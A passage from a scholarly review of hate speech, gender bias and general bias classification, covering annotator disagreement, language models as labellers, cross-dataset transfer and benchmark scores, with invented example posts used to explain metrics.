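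Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective, Google's classifier. When annotators assumed the author was not Black, Perspective's scores for texts containing the slur against Black people differed by 0.14 on average from the share of annotators who wanted the text reported. The average difference was 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Perspective never scored a text containing this slur below 0.40. In effect, it scores Black users' posts containing the word as if outsiders had written them.

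### Training on disagreement

If a dataset keeps every annotator's answer, nobody has to choose which annotator is correct, but a classifier still has to learn something from the answers. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, in which three annotators labelled each of 20,148 posts "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts.

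They report that 42.6% of the disagreement in the test set fell between "hate speech" and "offensive", with 405 of the 950 disputed posts receiving votes only for those two labels. In the other 57%, at least one annotator considered the post normal, so disputes about whether a post was harmful at all were more common than disputes about whether it was hateful or offensive.

The annotators had also marked the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. That suggests they noticed the same insult and differed over how serious it was. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, they can't rule out ordinary mistakes.

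They then trained the language model BERT in three ways. One version learned the majority label and another learned soft labels. A third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to reach its answer. In the table, an answer is correct if it matches the majority label.

| Training method | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, all disputed posts | Accuracy, hateful or offensive disputes | Average confidence when wrong on those disputes |
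|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 65% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 50% |

Neither alternative recovered the accuracy lost on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change the annotation, for example by rating harm on a scale instead of drawing a sharp line between hateful and offensive, or by recruiting annotators from the communities under attack. They warn that these annotators would need fair pay, support and a free choice about whether to take part, since the work exposes them to abuse aimed at people like themselves.

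The accuracy scores are a harsh test of methods designed to preserve disagreement. When three people split two to one, a randomly chosen member of the group agrees with the majority only two-thirds of the time. A model could therefore represent all three views well and still often miss the majority label. The fall in confidence may be more useful, because a platform could send uncertain cases to a person.

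Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report much better results from grouping annotators who tend to agree. Their method has four steps:

1. They calculate the agreement between each pair of annotators on texts that both labelled, using kappa when each text has a single label.
2. A clustering program sorts the annotators into a few groups, usually three, so that people who agree tend to be together.
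3. Each group's majority answer becomes a label, and a model learns to predict the labels of all the groups.
4. The final answer is the majority of the predicted group labels.

On hate speech data in 13 languages, the average macro F1 was 0.61 for models trained on majority labels and 0.74 for the best version of this method. These averages somewhat overstate the method's advantage. On the English data, the majority-label model scored 0.47, the same as a program that never flags anything. On isiZulu it scored 0.21, close to the score for giving every post the same label. Without these two languages, the averages are 0.66 and 0.72.

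In seven of the languages, the same three or four people labelled every post, so each "group" was one person. In the six languages with real groups, majority labels averaged 0.64, the best method that modelled annotators individually averaged 0.715, and the best method that used groups averaged 0.736. Most of the gain came from not merging the answers before training, and grouping added a little more.

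These results are compatible with the HateXplain study. Belay and colleagues also scored their models against majority labels, but they did not report disputed posts separately, so their models may have improved mainly on posts where people agreed. Grouping may also have helped because some annotators label too few posts for a model to learn much from each of them alone, and a group of similar people provides more examples. Neither study shows that a classifier can identify which side of a dispute is right.

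Models may be able to predict which texts annotators will disagree about. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to estimate from a text alone how widely annotators' ratings would vary. The best correlations between predicted and actual variation were 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. Such predictions could help researchers decide which posts need more annotators. But the models often underestimated disagreement on posts that split annotators into opposing groups. In one such post, the writer objected to men who call their girlfriends degrading names, and repeated the names. Three annotators found it inoffensive and two found it offensive.

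### Language models as annotators

Researchers can also get labels from a large language model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels on German TikTok comments posted to the accounts of six political parties. The goal was to detect hostility to immigrants without flagging criticism of immigration policy. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 each labelled about 26,000.

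Hakimi and colleagues asked both people and models whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment was labelled anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. They had first tried a single question with human annotators, but agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.175. With two questions, alpha was 0.49 in a pilot and 0.43 in the main study. The change also affected GPT-5.2, which flagged 30% of the comments with one question and 22% with two.

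The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority judgement of the crowdworkers. One classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.726 with 3,800 human labels and 0.771 with 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. Two of the other three also improved with the GPT-5.2 labels, while the fourth fell from 0.740 to 0.718. The human training labels cost $316 and the GPT-5.2 labels cost $28.

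The number of labels explains much of the improvement. When humans and GPT-5.2 each supplied 3,800 labels, GPT-5.2's were clearly better for one classifier and about as good for the other three. The human labels were also at a disadvantage, because only one person had labelled each training comment.

The models made some systematic mistakes. GPT-5.2 flagged comments about border control at a rate 49 percentage points higher than people did, and Qwen3.5 at a rate 55 points higher. A classifier trained on these labels could suppress ordinary political argument. Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made between 11% and 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A platform that asks people to review only uncertain cases would therefore catch fewer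 of these errors. Newer, stronger language models may not share these faults.

Using a language model still leaves the question of whose judgement counts. Hakimi and colleagues wrote the questions, and the votes of six crowdworkers determined what counted as an error. All six lived in Germany and most were white. An expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them. This supports the test labels, but they may not measure what immigrants would find hostile.

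### Labels for gender bias and general bias

Most of these experiments concern hate speech, offensiveness or toxicity, and the TikTok study covers only hostility to immigrants. Belay and colleagues also found gains on sentiment and emotion, so keeping annotators' answers separate can help with other subjective labels. However, neither task involves judging whether a text is unfair to a group. The slur study includes women's judgements of a gendered slur, but such slurs are only a small part of gender bias.

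The results on instructions probably apply to some kinds of bias more than others. Generic "he" suits prescriptive annotation because a rule can define it by its grammar. Doughman and Khreich's annotators agreed on it about as closely as annotators with detailed guidelines agreed on hate speech. A rule would help less with the archive's description of Dr Anderson, on which Havens and colleagues expect readers to differ. Cercas Curry and colleagues would presumably ask whether some of those readers had missed a familiar stereotype.

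For general bias, expertise and guidelines together may not be enough to make annotators agree. De Swart and colleagues had both when labelling Dutch government documents, and their annotators still agreed poorly, perhaps because official prose contains few of the slurs and threats that a rule can be based on.

The choice of annotators is equally unsettled. Kirk and colleagues had only women label their sexism data, which fits the advice to recruit people with relevant experience. No group of men labelled the same posts under the same guidelines, so their dataset can't show whether using only women changed the labels.

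## Whether a classifier built for one task can do another

One way to test whether general bias, gender bias and hate speech detection differ in practice is to train a classifier for one task and score it on another. A lower score may be due to the change of task, but it may also be due to other differences between the datasets, such as who labelled them and under what instructions. These differences can lower a classifier's score even when the task is the same.

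### Ten posts scored three ways

The example in the table below is invented so that only the task varies. It lists ten posts, their labels for each task, and the predictions of an imaginary classifier trained to detect hate speech.

| Post | General bias | Gender bias | Hate speech | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Women are animals and belong indoors." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flags |
| 2. "Drive every Muslim out of this street with bricks." | Yes | No | Yes | Flags |
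| 3. "Gay couples disgust me. Keep them out of this café." | Yes | No | Yes | Flags |
| 4. "Any woman who applies here deserves a slap." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flags |
| 5. "Girls are naturally tidy, so ask Priya to clean up." | Yes | Yes | No | Ignores |
| 6. "Every client should keep his receipt." | Yes | Yes | No | Ignores |
| 7. "Germans are punctual, so let Jonas run the meeting." | Yes | No | No | Ignores |
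| 8. "Shut up, you useless idiot." | No | No | No | Flags |
| 9. "My neighbour is Muslim and teaches chemistry." | No | No | No | Ignores |
| 10. "The bus was late again." | No | No | No | Ignores |

The classifier flags five posts, including all four that are hate speech, so its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/4 and its F1 is 0.89. The same five flags give lower scores against the other labels.

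| Labels used for scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for flagging all ten posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| General bias | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gender bias | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Precision is the same for hate speech and general bias, because every hateful post in the example is also biased. Recall is lower for general bias because the classifier misses the compliment to girls, the generic "his" and the remark about Germans. If hate speech is a part of general bias, a good hate speech detector used to look for bias should be right about most of the posts it flags but miss many other biased posts. When used to look for gender bias, it also flags posts that don't show gender bias, such as the threat to Muslims.

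The last column shows why comparing F1 scores between tasks can be misleading. Seven of the ten posts are biased, so a program that flags every post scores 0.82 for general bias, which is higher than the classifier's score. The same program scores only 0.57 for hate speech, because only four posts contain it.

A different definition of the same task can also lower the score. Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that a stereotype is enough to make a post hate speech. Under that definition, posts 5 and 7 become hate speech, and the classifier's F1 for hate speech falls from 0.89 to 0.73.

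### What a fair test needs

Datasets differ in more than their labels. One may contain tweets about a cooking programme and another Wikipedia editors' arguments. Their creators may have searched for different slurs, and the share of positive examples may be 10% in one and 80% in the other. The target groups may also differ, and what a classifier learns about one group doesn't reliably carry over to another. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) cites evidence that some hate speech datasets draw on few authors, and that classifiers do worse when tested only on authors absent from their training data.

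A fair test would hold all of this constant by using the same texts for all three tasks:

1. Researchers collect one set of posts, with enough stereotypes, generic pronouns and open attacks for each task.
2. The same annotators label every post for general bias, gender bias and hate speech. Different annotators answer the three questions in different orders.
3. The researchers train three copies of one model on the same posts. Each copy learns a different set of labels.
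4. They score each copy against all three sets of labels on new posts, which gives nine scores.
5. A second group of annotators labels the test posts under the same guidelines, which shows how far scores fall when only the annotators change.

The tasks differ in practice if a classifier's scores fall clearly more when the task changes than when only the annotators change. None of the experiments below makes this comparison, so each leaves some doubt about why scores fell.

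### Early tests between datasets

The studies reviewed in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, mostly from 2018 to 2020, show how much a classifier's performance can drop on a new dataset even when the task stays the same. Gröndahl and colleagues found that two neural networks lost more than 0.30 in macro F1 when moved from one Twitter dataset of hate speech to another. Swamy and colleagues used BERT, a stronger model, on four datasets of hate speech and offensive language, and found losses of 0.02 to 0.30.

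Some of the apparent loss came from inflated scores on the original data. Arango and colleagues examined two models with excellent published results on the Waseem-Hovy dataset. One extracted features from the training and test data together. For the other, researchers had duplicated rare examples before splitting the data, which artificially raised its score. Both models lost around 0.30 on a different dataset.

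Label names were a poor guide to whether a classifier trained on one dataset would work on another. Wiegand and colleagues found three datasets between which classifiers transferred well: Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the Founta tweets labelled for hate speech and abuse, and a collection of "flames", or angry personal attacks, from older online sources. Classifiers trained on any of the three scored above 0.70 on the other two, compared with about 0.60 or less when a dataset outside this group was involved. They attributed this to the three datasets' higher share of explicit abuse and less biased sampling.

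A classifier trained for a related task can outperform one trained for the task itself. Caselli and colleagues trained a BERT model on their own dataset of abusive language and tested it on a dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants, where it did better than a BERT model trained on the hate speech dataset itself. They credited the quality and amount of their data. If better data can outweigh the difference between abuse and hate speech, a low score when a classifier trained on one dataset is tested on another is weak evidence that their tasks differ.

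Fortuna and colleagues compared the labels of six datasets. They turned the words of each post into numbers that reflect how people use those words, averaged the numbers across all posts with a given label, and measured the distance between the averages. The posts labelled "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset were closer to "identity hate" in a set of Wikipedia comments than to the hate speech in Waseem-Hovy. Waseem-Hovy's "sexism" was closer to the Wikipedia label "toxic" than to "misogynous" in a dataset about misogyny. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that researchers define equivalent concepts in many different ways, which makes most of the datasets incompatible.

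The distances are not evidence that definitions alone are responsible, because an average of word meanings also reflects what people were talking about and where. Most of the Wikipedia labels sat close together, for example, which Fortuna and colleagues attribute partly to their shared source and partly to comments that carry several labels. When they ran Google's Perspective on the six datasets, its F1 for "hate speech" varied widely between datasets, even though the program and the nominal task stayed the same.

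In a later, larger study, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) analysed 1,698 classifiers using nine English datasets. Classifiers trained on labels such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" worked better on other datasets than those trained on "hate speech". The best predictors of success on a new dataset included the categories involved, the classifier's score on its own dataset and the share of unfamiliar words in the new one.

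A likely reason is that swear words and insults recur everywhere, whereas what counts as hate speech depends more on which group is attacked and how the term is defined. The result suggests that the kind of label affects how well a classifier transfers, even between closely related tasks. It provides little evidence about gender bias without abuse, such as the use of "his" in a job advert.

### What happened when Evans and colleagues merged nine datasets

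Evans and colleagues wanted to know whether existing datasets, most of them made for hate speech or abuse, could train a detector of general bias. They first had to translate every dataset's labels into "biased" or "non-biased", and some of the translations are debatable:

- In a multilingual hate speech dataset (MLMA), "disrespectful" became "biased" but "fearful" became "non-biased".
- In the Golbeck dataset of online harassment, which counts a derogatory term as harassment even between friends, every "harassment" label became "biased".
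- In StereoSet, sentences written to oppose a stereotype became "non-biased". One of them describes people in Ethiopia as fat and unathletic.

They then sorted the datasets into four overlapping groups and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on each. They also tested the classifier trained on group A on the other groups. Group A contains only tweets without target categories. The table gives F1 for the "biased" label.

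| Group | Datasets | Texts | Trained on the same group | Trained on group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Davidson, Founta, Golbeck | 125,128 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| B | Group A, hostile sexism tweets, Waseem-Hovy | 138,203 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| C | Group A, Dynamically Generated Dataset, MLMA, StereoSet | 184,606 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| D | All nine | 202,140 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The group A classifier seems to do fairly well on sexist tweets and less well on the more varied texts in groups C and D. But these scores make it look much better on texts outside group A than it is, because each larger group still contains all of group A. Evans and colleagues also split each group into training and test sets separately, so some of the test texts may have been in the group A training data.

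*Root Cause Analysis of Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans Fernandes, 2022), a master's thesis completed two years before the paper, gives more detailed scores for the same experiments. It reports a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.80 for the group A classifier on group D, but the two figures appear to be swapped. About 40% of the texts in group D are biased, and only a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.62 fit both that share and the scores for the "non-biased" label.

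Those figures allow an estimate of how the classifier did on the new datasets alone. About 54% of the biased texts in group D come from group A, the classifier's own group, and its scores there imply that it found about 84% of them. Its overall recall was 0.62, so it can have found only about a third of the biased texts from the other six datasets. The same calculation for group B suggests that it found roughly a third of the added sexist tweets, although its F1 was 0.84. These estimates are rough, since small errors in the published scores would shift them by several percentage points.

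A classifier trained on general abuse therefore missed most of the bias in datasets built for other purposes. As in the ten-post example, its precision was fairly good and its recall was poor, which would be expected if the new datasets define bias more broadly. But unfamiliar writing would produce a similar pattern. StereoSet and the Dynamically Generated Dataset contain sentences written for research, which don't look much like tweets. Evans and colleagues mention both new forms of language and new ways of expressing bias.

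### Adding data about gender

The same experiments give some evidence on whether it helps to train for several kinds of bias together. When the classifier chose between "gender", bias with no known category and "non-biased" on group B, its overall F1 was 0.88. Evans and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained on a general dataset plus a smaller one about a single category can identify that category with little loss of performance elsewhere.

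That conclusion may be too optimistic. All the "gender" texts in group B came from the two sexism datasets, while sexist tweets in group A had no gender label. To score well, the classifier had to learn which dataset a tweet resembled, whether or not it also learned to recognize content about gender.

Group D consists of group C plus the two sexism datasets and CONAN, a set of anti-Muslim statements and replies that rebut them. The next table compares the thesis's scores for classifiers trained with identical settings on the two groups.

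| Category | F1 in group C | F1 in group D |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Religion | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Profession | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Disability | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gender identity | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Nationality | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Age | 0 | 0 |

Performance improved by far the most on gender, followed by religion, the categories that gained data. The others barely changed, and gender identity got slightly worse. Evans Fernandes suggests that chance, or an overlap in vocabulary with the new gender texts, may explain the fall. These results show no sign that learning about sexism helped the classifier detect racism or bias against disabled people.

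Even the gain for gender is uncertain, because the test data changed along with the training data. Tweets from the two sexism datasets make up 63% of the "gender" texts in group D, and they may be easier to recognise than the "gender" texts in group C. A better experiment would keep the group C test data and change only the training data.

The age category had just 23 examples and always scored zero. Removing it raised the best overall F1 for group D from 0.61 to 0.68. Evans Fernandes explains that the score rose because the average no longer included a zero, not because the classifier had improved.

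### The same classifiers on film subtitles

Evans Fernandes also tried the classifiers on English subtitles from outside their test sets. The subtitles covered animated and comedy films and shows from 2010 to 2017, with over 2.6 million lines for each genre. Developers often use subtitles to train dialogue systems, so a bias detector might help clean such data.

For each run, Evans Fernandes randomly sampled 600 of the lines that a classifier had flagged as biased, excluding single-word lines. Two people checked each line against the project's definition of bias.

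| Classifier | Subtitles | Both people found bias | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, biased or not | Animation | 59 of 600 | 26 |
| Group D, target categories | Animation | 37 of 600 | 39 |
| Group D, biased or not | Comedy | 6 of 600 | 5 |
| Group D, target categories | Comedy | 3 of 600 | 6 |

In the best run, both people judged about 10% of the flagged lines to be biased, and at least one person judged 14% to be biased. The thesis calls these figures "accuracy", but they are precision, because nobody checked the lines that the classifiers had not flagged. The results therefore can't show how much bias the classifiers missed. Most of the lines that both people considered biased contained a derogatory term, and gender was the most common category.

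Evans Fernandes concludes that the datasets can't train a usable bias detector, at least when combined in this way, and rightly criticises researchers for rarely testing their data in practical applications. But precision depends partly on how common bias is in the text being classified, so the sharp drop in precision is not good evidence that detecting bias in subtitles is a different task from detecting it in tweets.

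Judging from its scores, the group A classifier wrongly flagged about 6% of unbiased tweets. With 35% of tweets biased, that gives a precision of about 0.89. If only 1% of subtitle lines were biased and the classifier made errors at the same rates, its precision would be about 0.13. Its error rates did change, since it flagged only 1.6% of the animation lines, but the example shows that a classifier can lose most of its precision even when its error rates stay the same. Subtitles also break sentences into fragments, which leaves both the classifier and the people checking it with little context.

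### Scores on the MBIB tasks

The MBIB benchmark lets researchers compare hate speech and gender bias detection with the detection of other kinds of media bias. Wessel and colleagues tested five language models on eight tasks and calculated F1 in two ways. One score pools all the texts for a task, and the other averages the scores from each dataset, so that small datasets count as much as large ones. The table gives the best result for each task.

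| Task | F1 on all texts together | Average F1 across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Racial bias | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Gender bias | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Text-level context bias | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Linguistic bias | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Cognitive bias | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Political bias | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Fake news | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Hate speech is the easiest task by the first measure, but gender bias is clearly easier by the second. The measures disagree because one dataset of comments supplies about 97% of the hate speech texts. Its labels rate toxicity from 0 to 1, and Wessel and colleagues use 0.5 as the cutoff. The score of 0.89 therefore mostly measures how well a model detects toxic comments, many of which may not attack a group.

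Scores varied much more between tasks than between the five models, which usually scored close together. This suggests that the data or the labels have a larger effect than the design of the model. The benchmark doesn't test transfer, so high scores on both hate speech and gender bias don't show that a model trained on one could do the other. Wessel and colleagues recommend multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once, and present the benchmark partly as a way to encourage it.

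*ChatGPT v.s. Media Bias* (Wen and Younes, 2024) compares GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's, with three smaller models (BART, ConvBERT and GPT-2) on six of the MBIB tasks. GPT-3.5 was given only an instruction, while the smaller models were first trained on the benchmark's labels. The "trained" columns show the best of the three.

| Task | GPT-3.5, all texts | Trained, all texts | GPT-3.5, dataset average | Trained, dataset average |
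|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Gender bias | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Racial bias | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Text-level context bias | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Fake news | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Cognitive bias | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Wen and Younes say GPT-3.5 did as well as the trained models on hate speech and text-level context bias, but for hate speech that is true only of the average across datasets. GPT-3.5 was far behind on gender bias by both measures, mainly because it flagged too much. For example, it flagged the complaint "I can't stand a Yankee voice commentating on football" on the grounds that the writer assumed football commentary was a job for men.

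Wen and Younes point out that the trained models had learned how the datasets' creators apply their labels, while GPT-3.5 had not. This gave the trained models an advantage that has little to do with understanding bias. The scores also depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data. The best average for racial bias is 0.87 here but 0.62 in the original benchmark, although both draw on the same collection.

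Wen and Younes also mention a model that Spinde and colleagues trained on several bias-related datasets together. It reached an F1 of 0.776. That figure alone does not show which datasets helped, or whether hate speech data improved the detection of other bias. To find out, researchers would need to remove one task at a time from the training data and measure the effect on each of the others.

### Giving a language model the definition

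A language model that takes instructions could in principle do all three tasks without retraining if the user just replaced the definition in the instruction. This works only if the instruction describes what the labels measure and the model follows it.

The GPT-3.5 comparison often failed on the first point, because a model that followed the instructions perfectly would still be marked wrong on many examples. Wen and Younes asked the model to write three possible instructions for each task, tried them on 60 examples, and kept the one that worked best. For fake news, the model had to look for emotional language and logical fallacies, not judge whether a claim was false. For hate speech, it had to judge whether the text seemed to promote hatred or discrimination against a specific group, but most of the MBIB hate speech labels record toxicity. For gender bias, it had to look for harmful stereotypes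 and gender roles, which would cover the compliment to girls in post 5 but not clearly the generic "his" in post 6.

It is hard to measure whether a model follows a definition, because the model can get many answers right without doing so. Suppose a model ignores its instructions and always gives the correct hate speech answers for the ten posts above. If asked about general bias, it would still be right about seven of them. Its 70% accuracy might be mistaken for moderate skill at detecting bias.

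A more informative test checks which answers change when the definition changes. Switching from the general bias definition to the hate speech definition should change only the answers for posts 5, 6 and 7, from "yes" to "no". Switching from gender bias to hate speech should change only four answers, with posts 2 and 3 becoming "yes" and posts 5 and 6 becoming "no". Researchers could report how many of the required changes a model made and how many other answers it changed by mistake. They should also reword each definition without altering its meaning, to check whether the model is reacting to the phrasing.

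A definition can also affect a model's answers about some groups more than others. The one Wang and Song used in their 2026 tests listed sex but not immigrants, yet it changed Hy4 Preview's answers about immigrants and did little to correct the model's errors about women.

Breaking a definition into separate questions, as Hakimi and colleagues did for hostility to immigrants, may work better than supplying it whole. For the three tasks here, a model could answer five questions about each post:

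- Does it concern a social group, and which one?
- Does it attack or degrade people because they belong to that group?
- Does it rely on a stereotype, including a flattering one?
- Does its wording treat one group as the default?
- Does the writer reject the hostile or stereotyped view?

A fixed rule could then turn one set of answers into three labels. Post 6 would count as gender bias because of its wording, and post 2 as hate speech because of the attack. If a platform changed its definition of hate speech to include stereotypes, it would need to change only the rule. A reviewer could also see more easily whether a mistake arose because the model misread the post or because the rule combined correct answers badly. The method would still need testing against posts that people had labelled for all three tasks. A model that misses a coded reference to a group on the first question would probably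 get the remaining answers wrong.
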